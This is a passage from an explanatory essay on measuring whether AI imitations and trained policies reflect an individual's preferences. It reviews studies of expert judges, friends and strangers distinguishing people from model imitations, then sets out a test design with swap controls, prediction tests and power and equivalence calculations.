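Guessing would score 20%, and the researchers had expected the experts to score at least 80%. The same ability to tell answers apart gives a lower score with five options than with two. On the signal detection assumptions described earlier, the experts' 51% corresponds to a d' of about 1.05, which would give 77% with two options. The predicted 80% would have been about 93%. So the experts could tell Dennett from the model fairly well, but much less well than expected.

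Unlike the other groups, the college graduates learned only that "a well known philosopher" had written one of the answers, so they could only guess which one came from a human. The blog readers did nearly as well as the experts. Most had a graduate degree in philosophy, and 64% had read more than 100 pages of Dennett. Reading 100 pages may be enough, or familiarity with philosophical prose may matter more than familiarity with Dennett, but the experiment can't separate these explanations.

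Knowing Dennett's views may even have misled the experts. On the hardest question, whether anyone could build a robot with beliefs, Dennett replied that today's smart machines have no beliefs because they aren't autonomous agents, and that the best way to make a robot with beliefs is still to have a baby. Only five of the 25 experts chose this answer. Eleven chose a machine answer that claimed some robots already have beliefs, and eight chose another machine answer, which the researchers had accidentally left longer than their rules allowed. Dennett later told Schwitzgebel that he wished he had added a sentence, because he did think of chess computers as agents of a very limited kind, so an expert who remembered this from his books had a good reason to reject his real answer.

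Participants also read the same cue in opposite ways. Dennett's answer on free will ended with a joke about having to institutionalise anyone who lacked it. Some readers found the joke too witty for a machine, while others took the sudden change of direction for a typical GPT-3 glitch. One reader said a more reliable cue was Dennett's use of first names for people he knew, a habit that identifies him very well but has nothing to do with his philosophy.

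In *GPT-3 Can Talk Like the Philosopher Daniel Dennett Without Parroting His Words* (2022), Schwitzgebel checked whether the model did well by repeating Dennett's sentences, as Gemini did with the reviewers' stock phrases. The model's 40 answers shared only five strings of seven or more words with the training texts, and another sixteen of six words. These strings were book titles and stock phrases such as "there is no such thing as a". A plagiarism checker found no passages similar to the training texts.

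Dennett was the person best placed to judge how faithful the answers were to his views. In Vice's *In Experiment, AI Successfully Impersonates Famous Philosopher*, he called most of the machine answers "pretty good" and a few of them nonsense or plain failures to understand his views. He said a few of the best "say something I would sign on to without further ado". His verdict on each of the 40 answers would have let the researchers check whether the answers that fooled the experts were also the ones he agreed with.

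### Authors and politicians

Newer models trained on one author's books can do better than human imitators. In *Readers Prefer Outputs of AI Trained on Copyrighted Books* (2025), language models and writers with graduate degrees in creative writing imitated well-known authors, and readers compared the results blind. When the models had only instructions and a few examples, readers with the same kind of training as the writers preferred the human imitations. After the models were fine-tuned on an author's complete works, trained readers had an estimated 74% chance of finding the model's version closer to the author's style, and general readers had an 80% chance.

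*Can Good Writing Be Generative?* (2026) also compares the trained writers' and general readers' preferences on style, which differed by 19.3 percentage points before fine-tuning and by about one afterwards. The paper concludes that fine-tuning makes AI writing "indistinguishable even to trained writers". But equal scores for two groups don't show that either group is guessing. Readers who pick the machine's version 74% of the time have noticed some difference between the versions, and they think the machine's is the better imitation.

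The trained writers also agreed with each other far more than general readers did. On a scale where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect agreement, the writers scored 0.54 to 0.58 on style, while general readers scored 0.07 to 0.22 across the study's questions. If most of a group's judgments are close to random, a tester may see no difference between two policies that a more knowledgeable group would easily tell apart.

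A good imitation of a politician's manner may still express different opinions from the politician's. In *Large Language Models can impersonate politicians and other public figures*, Herbold, Trautsch and colleagues (2024) had ChatGPT answer questions from the BBC debate programme *Question Time* in the role of particular panellists. A representative sample of 948 people in Britain rated how likely each answer was to have come from the person named. They rated the imitations as more authentic than the real answers, by 0.66 standard deviations when they saw one answer at a time and by 0.22 when they saw both together.

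These participants had some idea of who would say what, and weren't just approving anything fluent. When the researchers attached a real answer to a randomly chosen speaker, its authenticity rating fell by 0.46 standard deviations. But about half of the imitations differed in content from the real answers, and only a third were similar. An imitation's similarity to the real answer had almost no bearing on how authentic it seemed (the correlation was −0.16). An imitation that makes a different point may still fit the speaker's views, since a politician could have made several points in reply to the same question. Still, these ratings would be a poor check on whether a model had learned what a politician thinks.

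People who were very familiar with the speakers gave much the same ratings as everyone else, although there were too few for a firm comparison. Most people know politicians from speeches and interviews, where they are usually better prepared than on a live panel. The real speakers often used phrases like "I think", and ChatGPT rarely did. Viewers may have been comparing the answers with a more polished idea of the politician than the real one.

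### Friends and strangers rank the same replies

The clearest evidence that an observer's knowledge matters comes from Guo, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *Individual Turing Test*. A volunteer gave them about ten years of private messages, 72,652 in total. The researchers used these to build five imitations of the volunteer from a small open model, Qwen2.5 with 7 billion parameters. They combined three methods:

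- Fine-tuning trains an adapter on the messages, as in the annotator experiments.
- Retrieval leaves the model as it is, but searches the old messages for relevant ones and adds them to the prompt.
- Memory works like retrieval but draws on an organised store of memories.

Three of the imitations used one method each. The other two combined fine-tuning with either retrieval or memory.

The volunteer and all five imitations replied to 60 prompts. Half were everyday questions, such as "What news did you see recently?", and half asked about opinions and preferences, such as whether the volunteer cares more about facts or opinions when reading news. Judges ranked the six replies to each prompt by how plausibly they came from the volunteer. Seven judges had been friends with the volunteer for at least three years. The other five were strangers, who received a short profile covering education,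 work and demographics.

The friends ranked the real reply first more often than any imitation. The strangers most often favoured an imitation, and they ranked the memory-only version above the real reply significantly more often than the reverse. Both groups judged the same replies, so the difference must come from the judges.

Guo and colleagues give p-values for these comparisons but not how often each side won, so the win rates here are estimates. Five strangers judging 60 prompts make 300 comparisons, so the reported p-value of about 0.00000005 means that they put the memory-only version above the real reply about two thirds of the time. The friends did recognise the volunteer, but only by a small margin. They preferred the real reply to the best imitation with a p-value of 0.006, which over 420 comparisons corresponds to a win rate of about 56%, or slightly more if some comparisons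 are missing.

The p-values also assume that the comparisons are independent, but the same few people made them about the same 60 prompts. There was only one volunteer, so it is unclear whether other people would be as hard to imitate.

The model that strangers liked best had no fine-tuning, so it wrote more or less like an ordinary chatbot. When asked whether big or small cities appealed more, it gave a balanced and rather likeable answer that favoured big cities for their opportunities but mentioned sometimes wanting to slow down and enjoy a small town. The volunteer chose big cities, for the variety of people and experiences. A stranger with only a profile has little reason to prefer the volunteer's answer, but a friend may recognise its bluntness or remember the volunteer's taste for cities.

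### Style and opinions come apart

When friends judged, the two combined methods did best, followed by fine-tuning alone, with retrieval and memory alone last. This seems to be because the methods are good at different things. According to Guo and colleagues, fine-tuning mostly helped with everyday questions, where tone and brevity matter, while retrieval and memory helped more with opinions and preferences.

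The question about cities shows how this can happen. The version with fine-tuning alone said it was a tough one and both had their appeal, then asked, "What about you?" People do text like that, but the reply states no preference. The version with fine-tuning and memory said small cities were too slow to live in. This matches the volunteer's view, and the judges ranked the reply highest of the five imitations.

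Another of the paper's examples is less convincing. Asked about favourite films, the retrieval-only version named action and fantasy, such as *The Lord of the Rings*. The version with both retrieval and fine-tuning answered "Mostly sci-fi, like Interstellar". Guo and colleagues describe both answers as grounded in the volunteer's history. The volunteer may like both kinds of film, but their favourites can't be mostly action and fantasy and also mostly science fiction. Naming a specific film makes an answer sound like a real memory, whether or not it reflects the person's main preference.

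Preferences can also go out of date. The researchers gave the version with fine-tuning and memory between one and ten years of recent messages. Its replies shared more words with the volunteer's as they added years, up to about eight. Beyond that, the overlap levelled off and then fell slightly. The researchers suggest that the oldest messages reflect habits the volunteer no longer has. But word overlap is a crude measure, and they didn't have the friends judge these versions.

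A single test score can hide differences in how recognisable a model is in different kinds of conversation. Suppose Ana's friends recognise her model 80% of the time in small talk and 50% of the time when it gives opinions. If the test is split evenly between the two, the total is 65%. Another model might score 50% in small talk and 80% on opinions for the same total, but Ana would probably prefer that one for answering her emails.

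### Three minutes of texting

Shi, Jimenez and colleagues (2025), in *IMPersona*, had acquaintances chat instead of ranking finished replies. The 114 participants texted for three minutes at a time with either someone they knew or a model of that person. They then judged which it was and learned the answer before the next chat. The study modeled 12 people. The researchers matched the models' typing speed to each person's and added random delays, so that instant replies wouldn't give the models away.

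The table shows how often participants believed they were talking to the real person. The last column, calculated from these figures, shows how often participants would be right if half their chats were with the person and half with that model.

| Who was replying | Judged to be the person | Accuracy in an even mix |
|---|---|---|
| The real person | 70.5% | |
| Llama, fine-tuned on full message history, with memory | 44.4% | 63% |
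| Llama, fine-tuned on full message history | 42.1% | 64% |
| Llama, fine-tuned on 500 examples, with memory | 25.4% | 73% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet, prompted, with memory | 25.0% | 73% |
| GPT-4o, prompted, with memory | 5.4% | 83% |

The Llama model has only 8 billion parameters, yet with 500 training examples it did about as well as Claude. GPT-4o wrote polished, enthusiastic messages that revealed it was a machine. All these models date from 2024, so the table is a poor guide to what prompting can do now. The top row probably matters more, because it shows that participants mistook the real person for a machine in nearly 30% of chats. Even a perfect copy would therefore not have passed every time.

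Memory again seemed to help with substance more than style. Shi and colleagues gave participants a topic for each chat. Some topics needed personal knowledge, such as a favourite holiday, and others didn't, such as whether pineapple belongs on pizza. On a seven-point scale of how human the partner seemed, adding memory raised the fine-tuned model's score from 3.50 to 4.17 on personal topics and lowered it from 3.48 to 3.19 on general ones. Neither change is much larger than the uncertainty in the scores. But the pattern fits the rankings by the volunteer's friends, and the researchers noticed that the models sometimes forced irrelevant remembered details into conversations.

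How often participants texted the person and how much experience they had with AI predicted how well they did. How close they were to the person did not significantly predict it, and some participants failed to recognise siblings and close friends whom they rarely texted. So it helps to know how someone behaves in the setting of the test, which even people close to them may not know. For example, Ana's sister might know what Ana thinks about most things and still not recognise how she steers a robot.

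The most successful strategy was to ask about current events or the other person's surroundings. One topic was a party to watch American football, and participants who asked about the recent Super Bowl halftime show consistently identified the models. The models had no access to the news, so the question worked equally well whoever they were imitating, but it gave participants no information about anyone's preferences.

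### The Personal Imitation Game

Wellyanto, Isa and colleagues (2026), in *Who are you?*, returned to Alan Turing's original idea, in which a judge questions two hidden players at once. In their Personal Imitation Game, one player is the target and the other pretends to be the target. All three people know each other. For up to ten minutes they discuss an imaginary problem, such as how to get a baby elephant off the roof of a skyscraper, and the judge then decides which player is the target. The rules forbid personal questions unrelated to the problem, because a question like "What did I give you for your birthday?" would immediately reveal the target.

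Ten groups of three friends first played without AI. The researchers then built an imitation of the lead author using Gemini 1.5 Pro without fine-tuning. The prompt contained a 2,400-word autobiography, the results of a personality test, notes on his writing style and extracts from an archive of 434,085 messages. Twenty of his friends and colleagues played against the imitation, believing that all the players were human.

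| Players the judge chose between | Result | 95% interval | p-value |
|---|---|---|---|
| A friend and another friend imitating them | Chose the real friend in 17 of 30 rounds | 39–73% | 0.58 |
| The AI and a friend imitating the author | Chose the AI in 7 of 10 rounds | 40–89% | 0.34 |
| The author and the AI | Chose the author in 13 of 20 rounds | 43–82% | 0.26 |

None of these results differs clearly from chance, and only a very large effect would have been detectable in so few rounds. Wellyanto and colleagues hypothesize that the AI may imitate the author better than his friends do, but less well than he does himself.

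The last two rows are also hard to compare. The AI always faced the friends first, so by the time it faced the author, all 20 judges had read its messages and half had spent a round imitating the author. The author also had to keep up two chats at once, while each copy of the AI had only one.

The first row is not a human ceiling in the sense used for trained policies, because one of the two players was trying to deceive the judge and would earn $10 for succeeding. Friends would presumably have told the players apart more often if both had been themselves. The judges gave their choices an average probability of 80% but were right 57% of the time, which suggests that friends overestimate how well they know each other.

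In this game, closeness helps the impostor as well as the judge. The group with the closest friendships never identified the target, while the two next closest groups were right every time. With three rounds per group, this could easily be chance, and the researchers found no clear relationship between closeness and success.

### Emojis, elephants and values

After each game, Wellyanto and colleagues interviewed the players about how they had reached their decisions. The researchers sorted the cues into 12 types, covering writing style, personality and biographical facts. Most of the all-human groups relied on four of these: choice of words, habits such as typos and emojis, signs of diligence, and signs of sociability. They rarely used values and preferences as cues.

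The choice of topics may explain much of this. Nearly everyone wants to save a baby elephant, so the players had few chances to reveal preferences that set them apart. In the same way, Ana's and Ben's robots drive alike on an empty street. Judges can also use cues they don't mention, and interviews depend on people knowing why they made a choice. The study therefore shows only that these judges seldom reported using values, not that friends are bad at recognising each other's.

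The AI's writing style both helped it and gave it away. Of the seven judges who chose it over the author, five mentioned style as a reason. But many participants thought the style was overdone. One complained about "the overuse of emojis", and another noticed that "Yo bruh" had appeared three times in the same kind of message. A third pointed out that the author does write "let's gooooo", but usually at the end of a conversation, not so early. A count of favourite phrases would have missed this error, because only the timing was wrong.

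Some objections came closer to being about preferences. One participant insulted the AI's competence and got no reaction, but said the author "would've pushed back". Another thought the author would have been more proactive. These judges were predicting what the author would do in a situation, which is what a policy is supposed to get right. The AI's instructions to stay on topic may partly explain these differences, since they could discourage arguments.

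The imitation also depended on which of the author's messages the researchers used. An early version that used only his WhatsApp messages, mostly to family, was polite and reserved, while one that used only messages from the dating app Tinder was aggressively flirty. People who know him from different settings would presumably disagree about which version was more like him, so a tester's results may depend on which friends agree to take part.

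### What these tests measure instead of preferences

In the tests with friends, judges tried to tell one real person from imitations. They had the same task in the ten rounds of the Personal Imitation Game where both players were imitating the author. A test of whose preferences trained a policy instead compares machines trained for different people, and the two kinds of test can give opposite results.

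Suppose Ana and Ben each have an assistant that answers their emails. Both assistants are far too cheerful, so friends can tell them from their owners almost every time. But Ana's assistant declines meetings and Ben's accepts them, so anyone who knows how Ana feels about meetings can still tell which assistant is hers. The cheerfulness doesn't affect that judgment because both assistants are equally cheerful. Now suppose a better model makes both assistants write exactly like their owners, but both accept every meeting. Friends who chat with Ana's assistant about pizza will be sure it is her, even though it accepts meetings she would decline.

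Another difference is that these models learned from what people had written rather than from their choices. A model trained on Ana's emails will copy the angry replies she later regrets sending. One trained on her choices between drafts could be calmer than she is, just as her robot can drive more carefully than she does.

Close friends also know many facts that identify a person but don't reveal their preferences. One judge in the Personal Imitation Game recognised the author because he mentioned New Orleans, where they had been to a bachelor party together. If Ana's assistant mentions her street, a friend can correctly identify the assistant as hers without considering how it handles meetings. Strangers can't use this cue, but they also don't know what Ana wants unless the tester tells them.

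Researchers who have checked models directly against people's own answers report weak results. Wellyanto and colleagues cite a set of 19 studies of "digital twins", language models given more than 500 of a person's survey answers and asked to predict that person's responses to new questions and tasks. Across 164 outcomes, the average correlation between the twins' responses and the people's own was 0.20. The twins did only modestly better than the same kind of model given no information about the person.

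## Designing a test of preference fidelity

A sound test must check separately whether observers can trace a policy to the person it was trained for and whether that person would choose it over policies trained for other people. A friend might recognise Ana's assistant because it mentions her street, but that doesn't show whether the assistant serves her. Suppose Ana, Ben, Cleo and three others each train delivery robots for the same town.

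### Collecting choices and training the robots

All six people compare the same 500 pairs of clips and may answer "no preference". Several days later they judge 100 of the pairs again, with left and right reversed. The repeats show how consistent each person is, and the reversal reveals anyone who favours one side of the screen. The tester also includes a few pairs of identical clips, for which an attentive person should answer "no preference".

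*Revisiting LLM Homogeneity Through a Multidimensional Lens* (2026) used both checks on people who rated the similarity of chatbot replies. The raters gave identical replies the top score in 46 of 48 cases, but on reversed repeats they matched their earlier rating exactly in only 16 to 19 of 24 cases, depending on the question.

The tester then trains three robots on each person's choices. These three differ only in their random seed, which controls chance elements of training such as the order of the examples. All 18 robots start from the same policy and learn from the same number of comparisons. If Ben often has no preference, the tester randomly drops comparisons from each of the other people's sets to match his total.

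Repeated runs matter because training is noisy. In *Not Your Diary, Just Your Topic*, Romanova, Kiselev and colleagues (2026) trained a model twice with the same settings and seed, and its accuracy was 74.5% the first time and 73.5% the second. If Ana has only one robot, observers can't tell a quirk of that run from an effect of her preferences. If she has three, they can study the first and then try to recognise the other two, so only traits that her robots share will help them.

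The tester also trains three robots on a mixture of everyone's choices, to see whether personal training helps. These robots need their own training because hiding personal data from a model that was trained with it can exaggerate how much the data helps. Romanova and colleagues' model sorts news articles into categories with the help of a user's past articles. Hiding those articles from the trained model lowered its accuracy by 4.8 percentage points, but a model trained without them was only 2.3 points less accurate than the original. More than half of the 4.8-point drop came from the first model having learned to depend on the articles.

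A test with six trainers is better than one with three because observers are much less likely to match every robot to its trainer by luck. The chance is one in 720 with six trainers, compared with one in six with three.

### Choosing where to watch

The test should put the robots at street corners that weren't in the training clips, including some where the six people want different things. For each candidate corner, each person chooses between two scripted manoeuvres, such as waiting behind a pushchair or squeezing past it, and chooses again some days later. A corner separates Ana from Ben if each of them makes the same choice both times and their choices differ.

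Two people who answer at random will meet this standard at one corner in eight, so 200 candidates would yield about 25 false leads. A third round of answers helps remove these, because people with real preferences will mostly give the same answers again, while random answers would repeat the same disagreement only a quarter of the time. The third round also measures fidelity directly, by comparing how often Ana's robots and Ben's robots do what Ana chose.

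Picking the corners where the robots behave most differently would be easier, but it would also pick up accidental differences between training runs. Still, where people watch a policy strongly affects what they notice. In *Assessing Policy Updates*, Solomon, Amir and Ben-Porat (2025) had 280 people correct an agent's moves in a simple grid game. After each round, the software proposed the ready-made policy that best fitted the corrections, and most participants watched the old and new policies side by side before choosing one.

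When a new policy was worse overall, people who watched it on the board where they had made their corrections rejected it only 42.0% of the time. People who watched on a board that made the difference in scores as large as possible rejected it 72.7% of the time. Results on the correction board also overstated how often updates helped. In a group that received every update automatically, 74% of updates improved the agent on that board, but only 65% improved its average over 18 boards.

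The researchers told participants how many points everything in the game was worth, so the study doesn't show whether people can tell that a policy has learned their own preferences. But participants seemed to assume that their feedback had helped, which is a good reason not to tell Ana which robots are hers.

The selected corners show whether the robots follow their trainers where the trainers disagree. The tester should also add some randomly chosen corners to find out how much this matters on an ordinary delivery.

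### Masking the clips

The tester hides surface markers by replaying each route with the same animated robot, without sound, in clips of equal length. This removes Ana's beep, but it could also remove something she wants, such as a warning sound at blind corners. Smoothing the driving recordings carried the same risk. Half of the observers should therefore watch the masked clips and half the originals, so that the tester can measure how much the hidden cues affect the observers' judgments.

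With text, the tester can compare outputs of similar length and reading level. In *The Missing Coefficients*, Shen, Wu and colleagues (2026) personalised models by blending already trained ones according to a user's choices. In their main experiments, the users were personas played by language models, including a children's librarian and a literary editor. Among stories of similar length and reading level, the librarian persona preferred its own model's story in 33 of 33 decided cases, while the editor persona preferred the librarian's model in only 3 of 34. So the two models must have differed in more than length and reading level.

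### Everyone judges everyone's robots

Observers who don't know the six trainers now try to say who trained each robot. Meanwhile, in a swap control, each trainer watches pairs of robots at the same corner, without knowing whose they are, and says which one they would rather have on their street. The tester should ask Ana which robot she prefers before asking which one she thinks is hers, much as *Less Is Personal* (2026) asks people separately about a text's style and their overall preference.

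Both tables below use invented data and show only three of the people. The first three rows give the percentage of comparisons each robot won against the other two people's robots. The last row shows how often observers named the right trainer, compared with 33% for guessing.

In the first invented result, attribution is high but people don't prefer their own robots.

| | Ana's robots | Ben's robots | Cleo's robots |
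|---|---|---|---|
| Ana's verdicts | 38% | 64% | 48% |
| Ben's verdicts | 36% | 65% | 49% |
| Cleo's verdicts | 40% | 62% | 48% |
| Correct attribution | 90% | 86% | 88% |

On average, people's own robots win 50% of their comparisons. Similar tastes can't explain this result, because the tester picked corners where these people reliably disagree. Everyone likes Ben's robots best, perhaps because his answers were more consistent and so easier to learn from. If Ben had judged only his own robots against other people's, his 65% would have suggested that personal training worked. The observers may have found a marker that the masking missed, or a real habit that none of the three people cares about.

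The second invented result is the reverse.

| | Ana's robots | Ben's robots | Cleo's robots |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ana's verdicts | 70% | 38% | 42% |
| Ben's verdicts | 41% | 68% | 41% |
| Cleo's verdicts | 39% | 42% | 69% |
| Correct attribution | 36% | 33% | 35% |

Here people prefer their own robots 69% of the time, while the observers do about as well as if they were guessing. Training has passed on something that matters to each person but that strangers miss. Perhaps the observers watched the robots' speed, while Ana cares about how early they slow down near children. These robots shouldn't be rejected because strangers can't recognise them. However, Ana may dislike all the robots and be choosing the least bad, so she should also rate each one separately and compare her own with robots trained on everyone's choices.

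*Inference-Time Personalized Alignment with a Few User Preference Queries* (2025) had people compare personalised outputs with a standard one. Neither this comparison nor the PhD students' comparison with GPT-4.1 can replace the swap, because nobody judged an output personalised for someone else.

The result also depends on whose policy the tester swaps in. When Romanova and colleagues replaced a user's articles with a random user's, their model's accuracy fell by 10.1 points. It fell by 3.6 points with a similar user's articles and by 0.9 with an artificial history matched on topic. Most of the apparent personalization therefore came from subject matter. For users who weren't in the training data, the advantage of their own history over a similar user's was 0.65 points, with a 95% interval from −1.1 to 2.2. The tester should therefore also compare Ana's robots with those of the person whose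 choices are most like hers.

*PersonaJudge* (He, Qi and colleagues, 2026) tested language models as simulated evaluators. The models received a few of a person's past judgments of chatbot replies, then predicted which of two new replies that person would prefer, or whether they would stay neutral. Swapping in someone else's judgments made the predictions slightly worse.

| | Person's own examples | Another person's examples |
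|---|---|---|
| Judging harmlessness | 47.7% | 45.0% |
| Judging helpfulness | 51.5% | 47.1% |

The examples evidently contained some personal information, but the simulations weren't clearly better than always predicting each person's most common answer. For Ana, the equivalent would be a robot that always takes the wide path. The tester should include one because it might please her as much as the trained robots do.

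He and colleagues also looked at the 20% to 23% of items on which a person disagreed with the majority. The simulations gave the person's exact answer on about 36% of these, while always predicting the majority view would score zero. This is better evidence of individual learning than the overall accuracy, but still modest.

Shen and colleagues obtained much stronger results. In all six pairs of simulated personas they tested, each persona preferred its own model. One of the researchers also trained and judged image-captioning models in two roles, as a picture-book editor and a magazine editor. The researcher chose the matching model in 89 of 94 decided comparisons as the picture-book editor and in 93 of 96 as the magazine editor. But the two roles had sharply opposed tastes by design, and the researcher knew what the study was meant to show.

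### Predicting Ana's choices

A prediction test is harder to pass by using surface markers. One group of observers watches Ana's robots at some corners, then predicts which manoeuvre Ana herself chose at others. A second group makes the same predictions after watching Ben's robots. The beep doesn't help them predict her choices, and both groups can guess equally well from what most people want. If the group that watched Ana's robots does better, those robots' behaviour must contain information about her preferences.

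People find such predictions difficult even when they can learn from the person directly. Vélez, Leong and colleagues (2016), in *Learning and making novel predictions about others’ preferences*, invented 32 films that varied in mood, setting and genre. Observers watched a stranger choose between pairs of films from one half of the set, then predicted the stranger's choices between pairs from the other half. They were right 57% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. A statistical model with full information about the films' features was 59% accurate.

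Observers scored 77% in a separate experiment where a simulated person followed fixed preferences perfectly and the films came with keywords. Inconsistent choices are therefore probably one reason real people were hard to predict. Some observers also seemed to rely on their own tastes instead of the stranger's. A third group in the robot test should predict Ana's choices after seeing her earlier choices instead of her robots. If that group scores only 57%, the group that watched the robots shouldn't be expected to score much higher.

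### Questioning the robot directly

Brown, Schneider and colleagues (2021), in *Value Alignment Verification*, propose a "driver's test" in which the tester questions a robot instead of watching it drive. They count a robot as aligned with Ana if no other policy would do better under her reward. They look for a short list of questions that only an aligned robot would answer correctly.

Suppose Ana takes away 5 points for each close pass and 1 point for each minute. The tester asks the robot to choose between two pairs of routes:

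- A six-minute route with no close passes scores −6, and a three-minute route with one scores −8, so Ana prefers the slower route.
- A twelve-minute route with no close passes scores −12, and a five-minute route with one scores −10, so Ana prefers the faster route.

A robot that answers both questions as Ana did must treat a close pass as worse than three extra minutes but not as bad as seven. If no decision in town depends on where the value falls between three and seven minutes, the robot will always choose as Ana would. In one of the paper's grid worlds, two questions of this kind were enough to verify any robot that met the paper's assumptions.

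Those assumptions are strong. The robot must act to maximise some reward and answer questions according to it. Its reward and Ana's must also be weighted sums of the same features. If Ana cares about not startling dogs but the features don't include dogs, a robot could pass the test and still startle them. A trained network may not pursue any consistent reward, and a language model may not do what it says it would do. If the tester can ask only what the robot would do in particular places, passing guarantees nothing, because the robot might act differently next time.

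Ana probably can't write down her reward either, but Brown and colleagues also built tests from people's comparisons. In a driving simulation with an artificial person, the best tests classified every candidate reward correctly, and one of them had only six questions. A small pilot with real people's preferences reached 72% accuracy.

Unlike a discrimination test, this method also covers preferences that Ana shares with everyone else. If all six people's robots ignored red lights, observers might still tell the robots apart, but every robot should fail Ana's driving test.

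### Language models as judges

Language models could make many more comparisons than six people, but their verdicts can depend on irrelevant details, such as which output they see first. Shen and colleagues showed their language-model judges each pair of outputs in both orders, and the preferred output changed in 16.5% to 36.3% of cases, depending on the persona and task. The study's main win rates exclude these cases. On summaries of radiology reports, personalised models beat an unpersonalised blend in 88.4% of decided comparisons. Counting ties and order-dependent verdicts as half a win each reduced this to 74.0%.

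The order in which options are presented can also affect newer judges' verdicts. *Distill, Debate, Discover* (2026), which compares research ideas, found that when the order changed, GPT-5.6 Sol kept its verdict in at least 89.0% of comparisons and Claude Opus 4.8 in at least 80.3%.

The wording of a persona can matter even more. When Shen and colleagues paraphrased their persona descriptions, five of the six pairs of personas still preferred their own models, but the pair of a ward doctor and an emergency doctor did not. After the rewording, the ward doctor's verdicts depended on the order 73.4% of the time, up from 49.4%, and the persona chose its own model in only 34.5% of the 119 decided cases. Asking the same judge the same question again would not have revealed this problem, because the judges almost always repeated their decided verdicts hours later when the wording was unchanged.

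Judges may also reward visible signs of personalisation. In *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling*, people compared two answers to their own questions, one written with access to their personal memories and one without. With ordinary instructions, they preferred the answer that used their memories 38.7% of the time and the other answer 41.9%. An LLM judge given the memories chose the personalised answers much more often than people did, and it matched people's clear preferences only 59.6% of the time.

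A tester could try out the procedure with LLM judges, using both orders and several wordings of each persona, and then check a sample of the judges' verdicts against Ana's. The LLM judges shouldn't replace Ana in the swap control.

### How many judgments the test needs

Suppose observers' true accuracy in a two-way test is 65%. The usual aim is 80% power, which means an 80% chance of detecting the difference from guessing. The usual 5% significance level means that pure guessing would cause a false alarm 5% of the time. For a true accuracy p, the number of independent judgments needed is roughly

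n = [1.96·√(0.5 × 0.5) + 0.84·√(p(1 − p))]² / (p − 0.5)²

| True accuracy | Independent judgments needed |
|---|---|
| 75% | 29 |
| 65% | 85 |
| 60% | 194 |
| 57% | about 400 |
| 55% | about 780 |

As in Hong's pilot with game characters, judgments that share an observer or a clip aren't independent. If each observer makes a judgments and each clip receives b, then N judgments are worth about

N / [1 + (a − 1)·r(observer) + (b − 1)·r(clip)]

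independent ones. Here r(observer) is the correlation between two judgments by the same observer, and r(clip) is the correlation between two judgments of the same clip. Suppose 20 observers all judge the same 20 clips, with correlations of 0.05 and 0.1. Their 400 judgments are worth about 104 independent ones. Adding observers helps less and less, and with only these 20 clips the total could never be worth more than 200. Hong's 900 judgments were worth only about 85 by the wider interval calculated earlier.

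Clips from the same robot are also related, so thousands of clips can't make up for too few training runs. Romanova and colleagues found a 0.9-point advantage over topic-matched histories, with a 95% interval of 0.1 to 1.8 when they resampled both runs and users. An interval based only on the averages of their three runs was −0.3 to 2.1, which includes zero.

### When observers don't beat chance

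Suppose observers get 22 out of 40 independent two-way judgments right. That is 55%, which isn't clearly different from guessing, but the 95% confidence interval runs from about 40% to 69%. Observers with a true accuracy of 65% could get this score, and a test with 40 judgments would fail to distinguish them from guessers more than half the time. The result is therefore not a good reason to conclude that the robots are alike.

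To support that conclusion, the tester needs an equivalence margin, which is a range of accuracies that everyone agrees in advance to treat as practically the same as guessing. Suppose the margin is 45% to 55%. The tester calculates a 90% confidence interval and claims equivalence only if the whole interval lies within the margin. (This corresponds to two one-sided tests at the 5% level, one for each end of the range.) If 255 of 500 independent judgments are correct, the interval is about 47.3% to 54.7%, just inside the margin. The 40 judgments above are far too few.

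Showing equivalence often takes more data than showing a difference. If observers are guessing, a test needs about 860 independent judgments to have an 80% chance of showing that their accuracy is between 45% and 55%, or about 215 if the margin is 40% to 60%. The tester has to choose the margin before seeing the results, since almost any score will pass if the margin is wide enough.

A successful equivalence test applies only to the observers and clips used in it. To check that the observers can notice relevant differences, the tester should include two scripted robots, one of which gives pedestrians slightly more room than the other. If observers can't tell these apart, their failure to distinguish Ana's and Ben's trained robots is not evidence that those robots drive alike.
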